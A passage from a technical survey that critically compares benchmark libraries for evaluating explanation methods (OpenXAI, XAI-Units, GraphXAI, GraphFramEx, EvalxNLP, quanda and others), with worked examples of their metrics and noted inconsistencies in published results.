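The old sign scores probably depended on which class each explanation referred to. The gradients for "income below $50,000" and "income above $50,000" have opposite signs. If the code explained the class the model predicted, the signs would disagree with the coefficients for everyone predicted to earn below $50,000, even though the explanations were correct.

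SmoothGrad's robustness changed even more. In the original results for the Adult Income neural network, its RIS was −1.70 on a logarithmic scale, far lower than Vanilla Gradient's 5.01. In the revision it is 13.33, worse than the 12.95 for random scores, while Vanilla Gradient's is 5.73. The revised test alters the inputs by only about 0.00001. SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP all use random samples, and the differences between samples don't shrink with the change in the input, which probably explains why all three now do badly.

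Even the direction of these scores is unclear. According to OpenXAI's leaderboards, values closer to zero are better, but in the revised tables, lower values are better. For the German Credit logistic regression, SHAP's RIS of −0.230 is better under the first rule, and SmoothGrad's −4.780 is better under the second. The second rule fits the formula, since a more negative logarithm means the explanation changes less.

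### Fairness between groups

The fairness metrics on German Credit and Adult Income compare men and women. In the original results, Gradient x Input had the smallest gaps in PGU on both datasets, although it did poorly on fidelity. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but a method that explains everyone's predictions equally badly also has no gap, so a fairness score means little without the fidelity score.

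A gap in PGI between groups doesn't necessarily mean that explanations are worse for one group, either. A logistic regression's predicted probability changes little when it is already near 0 or 1. If the predictions are closer to 0 or 1 for men than for women, noise will move them less for men, and men's PGI will be lower even when every explanation is perfect.

On the leaderboards, PGI gaps range from 0.001 to 0.138 for the German Credit neural network, but none exceeds 0.009 for the Adult Income logistic regression. German Credit has only 1,000 people, with at most 300 in the test set, so some of its larger gaps may be due to chance.

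### A contradiction on the leaderboard

In the first logistic-regression table on OpenXAI's leaderboard site, agreement and PGI seem to rank Vanilla Gradient and Gradient x Input in opposite orders. Vanilla Gradient matches the known answer better, but Gradient x Input has the better PGI. A labelled screenshot in the paper confirms that the table is for German Credit.

| Leaderboard entry (logistic regression) | FA | RC | PGI |
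|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, Vanilla Gradient | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.149 |
| German Credit, Gradient x Input | 0.785 | 0.890 | 0.171 |
| Synthetic data, Gradient x Input | 0.785 | 0.890 | 0.171 |

The 0.950 is the highest possible score. OpenXAI computes FA for every K from 1 to 20 and takes the area under the curve. A perfect curve stays at 1 across 19 of the 20 units, which gives 19/20, or 0.950.

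The second and third rows of the table are identical, and so are the other five fidelity scores in those two entries. Two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to produce the same eight numbers to three decimal places, so someone most likely copied the synthetic row into the German Credit table. The revised results for German Credit support this, since they give Gradient x Input an FA of 0.171 and an RC of 0.122. The contradiction is therefore not evidence about the two methods or metrics.

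The Adult Income results contain a contradiction that copying can't explain. With logistic regression, Vanilla Gradient has an FA of 0.923, which is the perfect score for 13 features (12/13), but a PGI of 0.297. Gradient x Input has an FA of only 0.567 but a higher PGI of 0.395. Even random scores have a PGI of 0.326, which is higher than Vanilla Gradient's.

For numerical features, this should be impossible. If the evaluator adds noise with standard deviation σ to a set of features S, the weighted sum inside the logistic regression changes by a random amount with this standard deviation:

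σ √( Σ wᵢ² for i in S )

Adding noise to the features with the largest coefficients, in absolute value, changes the weighted sum most, and a larger change in the sum means a larger average change in the probability. With coefficients of 3 and −2 and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the change in the sum is 0.3 for noise on the first feature and 0.2 for noise on the second. Vanilla Gradient ranks the features by the size of their coefficients, so no method can beat it on PGI.

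OpenXAI also flips Adult Income's categorical features at random, which could disturb the order somewhat but can't explain SmoothGrad's PGI of 0.485. SmoothGrad has the same perfect rank correlation as Vanilla Gradient, so both should select the same top features. The PGI code must have ranked features differently from the RC code, possibly by taking the signs of the scores into account while RC ignored them. The contradiction is gone in the revised results, where PGI is 0.124 for Vanilla Gradient and 0.062 for Gradient x Input.

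### Planting the behaviour in the model

OpenXAI's predecessor XAI-Bench, which Yang Liu and co-workers released in 2021, calculates the correct attributions from the distributions used to generate its synthetic tables. Agarwal and colleagues criticise this approach because synthetic data doesn't represent real data and because a trained model may not follow the planted answer. OpenXAI's real datasets address the first problem, but the second still affects SynthGauss whenever the trained model falls short of the most accurate one.

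*XAI-Units* instead plants the behaviour in the model. Its developers set the numbers inside small neural networks by hand, so each network computes a known function without training. Each network tests one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one piece of a program. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, where 0 is perfect.

| Behaviour built into the model | Gradient x Input | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | LIME |
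|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| True if any of the inputs is true | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Gradient x Input errs because it multiplies the gradient by the input's value, so it gives no importance to a heart rate of zero, which is a very important input to a medical model. When one feature cancels another, the gradients inside the handmade network fall to zero, and gradient methods give neither feature any importance. KernelSHAP and LIME approximate the model with a weighted sum, which is a poor fit for models with strong interactions.

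Gradient x Input makes no errors on XAI-Units' weighted sum. OpenXAI's logistic regressions also use a weighted sum, but there its FA is only 0.555 for the synthetic data and 0.171 for German Credit. The right answer depends on what the scores are supposed to mean, and the libraries define this differently. In XAI-Units, the correct score is the change in output when a baseline value, usually zero, replaces the feature. In OpenXAI, it is the coefficient. With a zero baseline, a feature with a coefficient of 3 and a value of 0 should therefore score 0 in XAI-Units and 3 in OpenXAI.

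The handmade networks also exposed an error in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a gradient-based attribution method. One network has features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should ignore these features, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. XAI-Units found that Captum applied a correction step to the wrong layer, and the error fell to 0 when the step was moved to the right one.

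For comparison, the developers trained ordinary networks on the same data. With these networks, Integrated Gradients' error rose from 0 to 0.084 on the test where one feature changes another's weight. The networks had not learned the function perfectly, so part of the increase may come from the models, an ambiguity Faber and co-workers warned about.

XAI-Units also includes images and text, for which it relies on trained models. For text, the developers trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. On the more reliable version of the model, removing words one at a time earned a perfect score of 1.000 for identifying the trigger, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. The developers acknowledge that good results on such models may not carry over to models in real use.

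### Limits and the state of the leaderboards

OpenXAI handles only tabular data and feature attributions. A bank could use it to compare LIME with SHAP, but not to test counterfactual advice to a rejected applicant. None of its tests involve people, and Agarwal and colleagues say their metrics measure the reliability of explanations, not their interpretability. XAI-Units has no user studies either.

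In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues promised regular updates with text and image datasets, new metrics and new explanation methods. Anyone can submit a method to the leaderboards by sending its scores and code to the maintainers, who check them. In January 2026, the leaderboards still covered only six tabular datasets, leaving out the two medical ones, and listed only the six methods from the paper. Some fairness scores for Adult Income were still marked "TBD". The site also still showed the original scores, including the misplaced German Credit row, almost two years after the revised paper replaced many of them.

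## GraphXAI: planted subgraphs for graph neural networks

GraphXAI is roughly the equivalent of OpenXAI for graph data instead of tables. It includes a generator of artificial data whose correct explanations are known, several real datasets, eight explanation methods and five metrics. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, by Chirag Agarwal and three co-workers, introduced the library. Agarwal was also first author on the OpenXAI paper.

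### Masks over nodes, links and features

In each layer of a graph neural network, every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. After three layers, the prediction for a node can depend on anything up to three links away. An explanation of that prediction is a mask that scores the parts of this neighbourhood. A node mask scores the nodes, a link mask the links, and a feature mask the features attached to a node. Suppose a bank's network links clients with similar accounts. To explain why the model rates one client a bad risk, a node mask might give high scores to two other clients who defaulted, and a feature mask to the client's loan amount.

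Libraries for images and tables don't suit such explanations. Quantus expects an array of scores with the same shape as the input, but a graph has two inputs, a table of node features and a list of links. Neighbourhoods also differ in size, and their nodes have no fixed order, so an evaluator can't remove a regular region as it would a rectangle of pixels. An evaluator can replace a pixel with an average colour, but a link is either present or absent, and deleting it also cuts off the messages that other nodes send through it.

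### How ShapeGGen plants its shapes

GraphXAI's generator is called ShapeGGen. With the settings for its standard dataset, SG-Base, it works as follows:

1. Start 1,200 small networks, each from a copy of the same shape, a "house" of five nodes.
2. Add about six nodes to each small network. Each new node links to an existing one, and nodes that already have many links are more likely to receive it. This produces a few hubs and many sparsely linked nodes, as in many real networks.
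3. Link some of the small networks together, but undo any link that would put a node next to more than two houses. Keep the largest connected piece.
4. Label each node by the number of houses in its immediate neighbourhood, minus one. A node next to one house gets the label 0, and a node next to two gets the label 1.
5. Give each node 11 features, four of which depend on its label while the others are mostly noise. A further setting controls a protected attribute, which stands for something like gender.
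6. Adjust the noise features so that linked nodes with the same label resemble each other, a property called homophily.

The resulting graph has 13,150 nodes. For each node, the planted node mask marks every house node within three links, because the model has three layers. The link mask marks the links among those house nodes and the node itself, and the feature mask marks the four informative features.

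Users can change the shape, the size of the network, the number of classes and the share of informative features. Enlarging the small networks around the same shape makes the distribution of links more uneven. A negative homophily setting makes linked nodes differ (heterophily). The generator sets the protected attribute equal to the label, then flips it with a chosen probability. A probability of 0.5 leaves the attribute unrelated to the label. The "strongly unfair" dataset uses 0.75, which gives a correlation of only about −0.5.

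According to the paper, ShapeGGen avoids three of the pitfalls that Faber and co-workers described: several valid reasons for one label, models too weak to learn the planted reason, and answers that are easy to guess. The first claim is doubtful because four features also carry information about the label, so a model can use them and make little use of the houses. The published tables don't give the accuracy of the trained models, so readers can't rule out the second pitfall either.

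The planted masks also include houses that don't affect the label, such as one three links away, because the label depends only on how many houses are in the immediate neighbourhood. An explanation that marks exactly the houses that were counted can therefore score lower for leaving out the others.

### Molecules and networks of people

GraphXAI also includes four sets of molecules in which chemistry supplies the right answer.

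| Dataset | Molecules | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1,768 | Chemical groups associated with mutations, such as NH₂ and NO₂ |
| Benzene | 12,000 | A benzene ring |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 8,671 | A fluoride atom and a carbonyl group (C=O) |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 1,125 or 4,326 | An unbranched alkane and a carbonyl group |

The paper gives one of the two figures for Alkane-Carbonyl in its text and the other in a table. MUTAG originally had 4,337 molecules, but the developers kept only those whose label matched the presence or absence of five chosen chemical groups. This filtering makes the planted answers more reliable, but it also makes the task easier than real toxicology.

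Three further datasets have no planted answers. They are networks of 1,000 German bank clients, 18,876 defendants released on bail and 30,000 credit-card customers.

### The five metrics

Graph explanation accuracy (GEA) measures the overlap between an explanation and the planted answer. TP is the number of parts that both mark, FP the number that only the explanation marks, and FN the number that only the planted answer marks:

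GEA = TP / ( TP + FP + FN )

Suppose an explanation marks five atoms, four of them in a six-atom benzene ring. Then TP = 4, FP = 1 and FN = 2, so GEA is 4/7 = 0.57. If a molecule has several valid answers, GEA uses the score for the best match. The paper treats each ring as a separate answer, so an explanation that marks all 12 atoms of two separate rings would score only 6/12 = 0.5.

Graph explanation unfaithfulness (GEF) needs no planted answer. It keeps only the parts that the explanation ranks highest and compares the model's output with the original. S is the original neighbourhood, S′ the masked one, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

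GEF = 1 − exp( −KL( f(S) ‖ f(S′) ) )

If the model's probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.226 and GEF is 0.20. If they don't change, GEF is 0, the best score.

Graph explanation instability (GES) compares the mask M for the original with the mask M′ for slightly altered copies that the model treats almost identically:

GES = max over altered copies of D( M, M′ )

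D is the cosine distance, which is 0 for proportional masks and 1 for masks with no overlap.

Counterfactual unfairness (GECF) uses the same distance but changes only the protected attribute, giving a mask Mₛ:

GECF = D( M, Mₛ )

A low score is desirable if the attribute is unrelated to the label, but the developers expect a high score if the two are related, because the explanation should then change.

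Group unfairness (GEGF) compares the model's statistical parity, SP, before and after masking. This is the gap between two groups in how often they receive a given prediction:

GEGF = | SP(original predictions) − SP(predictions from the explanation alone) |

If a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10. If it approves 58% and 53% when given only the highlighted parts, the gap is 0.05. GEGF is the change in the gap, here 0.05, which means that half of the disparity is lost in the explanation.

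### What the benchmark found

The developers compared eight explanation methods against random masks, keeping the top 25% of each explanation. Four of the methods use gradients, and the other four were designed for graphs. GNNExplainer searches for a mask that preserves the prediction, PGExplainer trains a network to produce such masks, PGMExplainer fits a simpler probabilistic model to the effects of perturbations, and SubgraphX searches through candidate subgraphs. The table gives the results for node masks on SG-Base.

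| Method | GEA (higher is better) | GEF (lower is better) | GES (lower is better) | GECF (lower is better) | GEGF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.920 | 0.763 | 0.023 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.806 | 0.159 | 0.039 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.263 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.432 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.727 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
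| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.431 | 0.233 | 0.027 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.096 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.217 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.745 | 0.241 | 0.035 |

SubgraphX is the most accurate and most faithful method, but it is far less stable than PGExplainer. Its accuracy is still low, at 0.324. Three methods match the planted subgraphs less well than random masks do.

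For link masks, accuracy and faithfulness rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. SubgraphX again has the best GEA, 0.271, but its GEF of 0.548 is worse than the 0.419 of random masks. PGExplainer has the best GEF, 0.171, and the worst GEA, 0.117. The paper still calls SubgraphX's link explanations the most reliable on average.

The molecules show the same conflict. Here are three of the methods, with GEA first and GEF second.

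| Method | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.044 / 0.590 | 0.108 / 0.513 | 0.087 / 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.049 / 0.443 | 0.044 / 0.182 | 0.091 / 0.174 |
| SubgraphX | 0.039 / 0.611 | 0.371 / 0.513 | 0.008 / 0.466 |

On Benzene, SubgraphX finds the ring far more often than any other method, yet giving the model only the part of the molecule it selects changes the output as much as using a random mask. Integrated Gradients mostly misses the ring but preserves the output best. The model may not rely on the whole ring, or it may respond unpredictably to a ring without the rest of its molecule. The two scores are consistent with both possibilities.

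For feature masks, all the methods have a GEF between 0.015 and 0.017, which the paper interprets as highly faithful, but random masks score 0.016. Hiding most of the features evidently changes the output very little, whichever ones remain, so the test can barely distinguish good feature explanations from bad ones.

### How the results change with the graph

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* reports that explanations were 56% more faithful on homophilic graphs than on heterophilic ones. Unfaithfulness was 60% lower when the planted shape was a triangle instead of a house, which the developers take as evidence that explanation methods fail when the correct explanation is larger.

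Those two datasets differ in more than the size of the shape. The two classes are equally common in the triangle graphs, while one is twice as common as the other in the house graphs. The features also separate the classes less clearly in the triangle graphs. Keeping a fixed 25% of the nodes may also cut off more of a house than of a triangle. The paper gives an average GEF of 0.75 for the house graphs, but the eight methods in its main table average 0.48 on SG-Base, so the two experiments must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

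PGMExplainer scored best for fairness on the strongly unfair graphs because its explanations changed most when the protected attribute changed. But they also change on SG-Base, where the attribute is irrelevant, with a GECF of 0.791 against 0.763 for random masks, so its success probably reflects general instability. The other methods' low scores aren't necessarily failures, because a model that counts houses doesn't need the protected attribute, and a faithful explanation of that model should stay the same when the attribute changes.

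### GraphFramEx: necessary and sufficient explanations

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, also object that a model may not follow the planted answer, so they use two fidelity measures instead:

fid₊ = share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed

fid₋ = share of predictions that change when only the explanation is kept

A high fid₊ means that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low fid₋ means that it is sufficient. GEF corresponds to fid₋, so GraphXAI's benchmark has no test of necessity. The characterisation score combines the two measures as a harmonic mean, here with equal weights:

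characterisation = 2 · fid₊ · (1 − fid₋) / ( fid₊ + 1 − fid₋ )

An explanation method with fid₊ = 0.2 and fid₋ = 0.05 scores only 0.33, whereas the plain average of 0.2 and 0.95 is 0.58. A method can't make up for unnecessary explanations by producing sufficient ones. This matters because most of the methods Amara and colleagues tested on ten real networks were good at finding sufficient explanations, but only three reached a fid₊ above 0.6 in any setting.

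Saliency, a plain gradient method, had the best overall score on the real networks but was among the least accurate on simple synthetic networks with planted shapes. PageRank, which ranks links by how easily a random walk from the node reaches them and does not use the model, did best on the synthetic networks. The planted shape surrounds the node in those networks, so any method that favours nearby links does well. GraphXAI's benchmark compares its methods only with random masks. Since every ShapeGGen node lies next to a house-shaped subgraph, a distance-based baseline would have been a harder test of whether the answers are easy to guess.

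The ranking changed again on a network of eBay purchases with about 289,000 nodes, where GNNExplainer was clearly the best at explaining correctly detected frauds. Amara and colleagues attribute this to its separate scores for links and features, which provide different evidence about fraud.

GraphFramEx's results thus conflict with GraphXAI's results, which favor SubgraphX, but they are consistent with GraphXAI's finding that Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, has the lowest GEF on all three sets of molecules. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between scoring explanations against planted answers and scoring them by fidelity, rather than from the libraries themselves.

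### Fragments that the model has never seen

Fidelity measures for graphs have the out-of-distribution problem described earlier, often severely. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives MUTAG as an example. The NO₂ group that makes a molecule mutagenic has only two links, so in a sufficiency test, a model trained on whole molecules has to classify a tiny fragment. The paper shows mathematically that fid₊ and fid₋ can fail to identify the better explanation, and it proposes more robust versions.

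The robust measures agreed better with known right answers on synthetic and real data. This is encouraging, but the evidence still depends on planted answers, which the measures were designed to work without.

*NICE* (2026) reports that masking links in a dataset called R-Count damaged the model's prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale when the correct explanation guided the masking, and by 0.59 when a random one did. A test based on such masking could hardly identify the correct explanation. Adding noise instead reduced the damage to 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. On a second dataset, R-Max, noise caused damage of 0.14 with the correct explanation and 0.13 with the random one, so a gentler perturbation doesn't automatically make a better test.

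Other researchers change the model or the replacement values. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a substitute model that can handle partly masked links. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) replaces a node's features with those of a node drawn from the dataset, so the new values are at least realistic.

### A benchmark for links as well as nodes

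Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, also avoid planted answers. Their team, which includes Alan Perotti of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, generated about two million explanations for ten tasks, half of them predictions about nodes and half about links. Besides computing time, they use three metrics:

- Stability is the similarity of explanations from repeated runs on the same input, with 1 for identical results.
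- Effective Compactness is the number of top-ranked links or features that the evaluator must change before the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100.
- Pertinence compares the explanation's removal order with random orders. It is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the model's output further.

For instance, if the output falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 under the explanation and to 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 under a random order, pertinence is 2/4 = 0.5. The explanation is never worse than the random order, but ties count against it. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that, because of ties, a score below 0.5 does not prove that an explanation is bad, yet in their guidelines they tell practitioners to reject such explanations as worse than random.

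These are their average results for five of the eight methods when the task was to classify nodes.

| Method | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, links | Feature changes needed | Links removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
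| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

They recommend Input × Gradient for most purposes because it takes less than 0.03 seconds and is nearly always among the best methods. This is consistent with the good fidelity scores GraphXAI reports for Integrated Gradients on molecules. Their results can't confirm or refute SubgraphX's lead, because they excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer for not meeting their requirements. These included producing scores for both links and features on every type of task.

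Nerini and colleagues used saliency differently from GraphFramEx, which may explain why its poor result seems to contradict that study. They scored links and features separately, whereas Amara and colleagues scored the nodes and gave each link the average score of its two ends. For features, the result also fits Picard and colleagues' finding that replacing values favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input.

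Effective Compactness is meant to represent the mental effort of reading an explanation. No people took part in the evaluation, so it remains an assumption that an explanation needing 25 changes is easier to follow than one needing 50. The library is also proprietary, which makes the results harder to reproduce than GraphXAI's.

### Unstable explanations of random graphs

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested GNNExplainer on a problem with a well-understood solution. Their models had to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, nodes are linked at random and most have a similar number of links. Barabási–Albert graphs grow by preferential attachment and have hubs. Each node had four features: its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links,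 the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked, and its core number, which measures how densely connected its surroundings are.

Every model reached 100% accuracy. The number of links should have been the decisive feature, but GNNExplainer often ranked the neighbours' links or the core number as high or higher. The importance scores also changed with the type of model, the number of layers and even the random seed.

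The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence than it appears. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node adds three links, nearly every node has core number 3, while core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A model could therefore separate the classes by core number alone, and a faithful explanation of that model would be based on core number.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov recognise two possible causes of the changes between seeds. A new seed may lead the model to a different solution, which a faithful explanation should reflect, or GNNExplainer may be unstable. Nerini and colleagues' results support the first cause, since repeated runs of GNNExplainer on an unchanged model gave feature explanations with a stability of 0.96 to 0.97. GraphXAI's results support the second, since GNNExplainer's feature masks had an instability of 0.999 after tiny changes to the input, about the same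 as random masks. The two tests measure different things. Explaining one fixed model repeatedly on the random graphs would show which cause matters there.

### What GraphXAI leaves out

GraphXAI's benchmark covers predictions about single nodes and whole graphs, but not predictions of missing facts in a knowledge graph, where each link has a type, such as "works for". Its metrics take masks as input, so they can't score a logical rule or a written explanation.

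Most of GraphXAI's real data with known correct explanations is chemical, and the developers applied only GEA and GEF to it. Stability tests would require changing a molecule slightly while keeping it plausible, which is hard, and fairness tests would require protected attributes, which molecules don't have.

None of GraphXAI's metrics involve people. A chemist might learn more from an explanation that marks two atoms of a benzene ring than from one that marks all six plus several other atoms, or might need to see the whole ring to recognise it. GEA would score the two-atom explanation at 2/6 = 0.33 in either case.

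## Libraries for text, training examples and other explanation types

An evaluator can remove pixels, table columns or graph nodes from a model's input and measure how the output changes. Words in a text and moments in a signal can be removed too, so libraries for such data mostly adapt existing tests. Explanations that name training records, propose a different input or give a reason in a sentence make different claims and need different tests.

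### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

These are the formulas for the two removal tests for text mentioned earlier:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

Suppose a model gives "A dull plot but superb acting" a 0.90 probability of being a positive review. One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "acting".

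| Highlighted word | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output for the word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

"Superb" scores well on both tests, but the tests can also give conflicting results. In "Superb, wonderful acting", deleting "superb" barely lowers the output because "wonderful" remains. An explanation that highlights only "superb" therefore has poor comprehensiveness, even though that word alone is sufficient for the prediction.

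Both tests are available in ferret, a library that has five attribution methods and six metrics for text classifiers. Inseq computes attributions for generated text but has no built-in metrics. In an example from its *v0.6.0* release notes, it traces GPT-2's choice of the word "hospital" back to "sick" in an earlier sentence.

### EvalxNLP

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalxNLP* that deleting whole words measures fidelity inaccurately. Here too, deletion can produce unfamiliar inputs, such as "A dull plot but acting", which is hardly a sentence. Their library uses softer versions of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and these versions set some of the numbers to zero at random. For example, a word with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and loses about 80% in the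 comprehensiveness test.

EvalxNLP evaluates eight attribution methods with nine metrics. Two are the soft tests, and two other fidelity metrics remove or mask the top-ranked words step by step. Entropy and the Gini index measure brevity, using the same ideas as Quantus. The other three measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the label.

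If an annotator marks "but superb acting" and the explanation highlights only "superb", the highlighted word is correct but two of the three marked words are missing. Token F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing words, is 0.5. A stricter metric, IOU-F1, counts a match only if the words marked by both make up more than half of the words marked by either. Here they make up a third, so there is no match.

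Three datasets come with such annotations: 2,000 film reviews, 20,000 social media posts labelled for hate speech, and about 550,000 pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other. Some of the results for the film reviews are below.

| Method | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | Stepwise removal (lower is better) | Gini index (higher is better) | Token F1 (higher is better) |
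|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.882 | 0.492 | 0.295 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.891 | 0.515 | 0.294 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.920 | 0.423 | 0.294 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.947 | 0.426 | 0.316 |
| SHAP with interactions | 0.185 | 0.091 | 0.937 | 0.285 | 0.296 |
| Saliency | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.292 | 0.295 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT is the most faithful method, particularly on the soft metrics. In their own table, however, Saliency has the best score on both soft metrics, while DeepLIFT ranks seventh of eight on comprehensiveness and sixth on sufficiency. DeepLIFT is best only on stepwise removal, where Saliency is worst.

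How evenly each method spreads its scores may explain part of this reversal. Stepwise removal uses only the ranking of the words, but the soft tests use the size of each score. A method that gives many words fairly high scores disturbs more of the text in the comprehensiveness test, so the output falls further. The two methods with the most even scores, Saliency and SHAP with interactions, have the highest comprehensiveness. But more even scores should also help with sufficiency, where SHAP with interactions comes last.

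The fourth fidelity metric, which the table omits, averages the model's performance as the top-ranked words are masked. All eight methods score between 0.488 and 0.515. If the metric measures accuracy, these scores are about what guessing would achieve on a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The published comparison doesn't include a random explanation, which would have shown whether any of the methods do better than chance.

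### Time series

Two libraries, time_interpret and XTSC-Bench, evaluate explanations specifically for time series. Peter and colleagues found that developers last updated time_interpret in September 2025 and XTSC-Bench in October 2023. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) warns that metrics from general libraries can lead to wrong conclusions about time series, yet the software takes its own metrics from Quantus, a general library.

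XTSC-Bench is still useful for its data. It gives access to six kinds of synthetic time series with known correct explanations, and to two public archives with 158 datasets in total. The archives don't include correct explanations.

time_interpret has two metrics designed for time series, Mask Information and Mask Entropy. Both measure how well an explanation picks out a stretch of the signal that is known to matter. They therefore need a ground-truth explanation, which only synthetic data has in these libraries. For real electrocardiograms, a cardiologist would need to mark the relevant stretches, and the metrics would then measure plausibility.

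No metric in either library handles explanations in terms of frequency. Peter and colleagues trained a model to tell male from female speakers by how they say "nine". Importance scores for each moment were scattered over the peaks of the sound wave. When they scored each frequency instead, the highest scores fell in the range where male and female voices differ, roughly 90 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women. A removal test would be hard to apply to this clearer explanation, because removing one frequency changes the signal at every moment.

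### Why training examples need their own tests

Some methods explain a prediction by scoring each training record's influence on it. The direct way to test a score is to retrain the model without that record, because deleting a record after training doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Retraining separately for each of thousands of records usually takes too much computation.

Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, collected cheaper tests into a library. Several of them also developed Quantus. The most direct test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It trains new models on random subsets S of the training data and checks whether the influence scores τ predict their outputs:

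LDS = rank correlation over S of ( Σ τᵢ for i in S , output of the model trained on S )

Suppose the influence scores of four training records are 3, 1, 0 and −2.

| Records used for training | Sum of influence scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 4 | −2 | 0.4 |

The sums put the last two subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8.

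Retraining was a weakness of ROAR because it replaced the model being explained. It is easier to justify for training-example explanations, because some of these methods are designed to predict the effect of retraining. Others only find similar training records, so a low LDS is weaker evidence against them.

The test also assumes that influences add up. If the training data contains two copies of a photograph, leaving out either one changes little, but leaving out both may change a lot, and no pair of fixed scores can represent both effects. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of retraining also varies with the model's random starting values and how the training records are grouped into batches. It also found that influence functions, a well-known method, estimate a small local change to the model, while retraining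 changes the whole model.

By default, quanda trains 100 models on subsets of the training data for each Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS) benchmark. This is why LDS takes the most computation of any test in the library, according to quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* page. But users can download the trained models and reuse their outputs for every explanation method.

### Planted faults in the training data

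Most of quanda's other tests plant something in the training data and check whether the explanation finds it. For their demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues altered Tiny ImageNet in several ways:

- They gave 30% of the images a wrong label. A mislabelled image tends to be the main evidence for its own label, so a good method should give it a strong influence on itself. The score depends on how quickly someone who checks the images in order of this influence would find the errors.
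- They added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images, so that the model could learn the box as a shortcut. When the model labels a test image with a box "pomegranate", the explanation should point to training images with boxes.
- They merged all breeds of cat into one class and did the same for dogs. For a Persian cat, the top training example should still be a Persian cat.
- They added 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball". The explanation of a panda sketch that the model calls "basketball" should name other panda sketches.

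Two other tests do not require a planted fault. One scrambles the model's parameters and checks that the influence scores change, as Quantus's randomisation test does for heatmaps. The other counts the different training records that appear in the explanations and divides by the maximum possible. If a method lists five records for each of 100 test images, up to 500 different records could appear. If only 20 do, the method scores 20/500 = 0.04, and its explanations probably reveal little about individual predictions.

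### Results for training examples

Bareeva and colleagues compared four methods and a random baseline on Tiny ImageNet, but published the scores only as a chart. They warn that they ran simplified versions of the methods. To keep computing times feasible, they applied influence functions and TracIn only to the network's final layer. TRAK normally combines several trained models, but they used one, because quanda explains the decisions of a single model.

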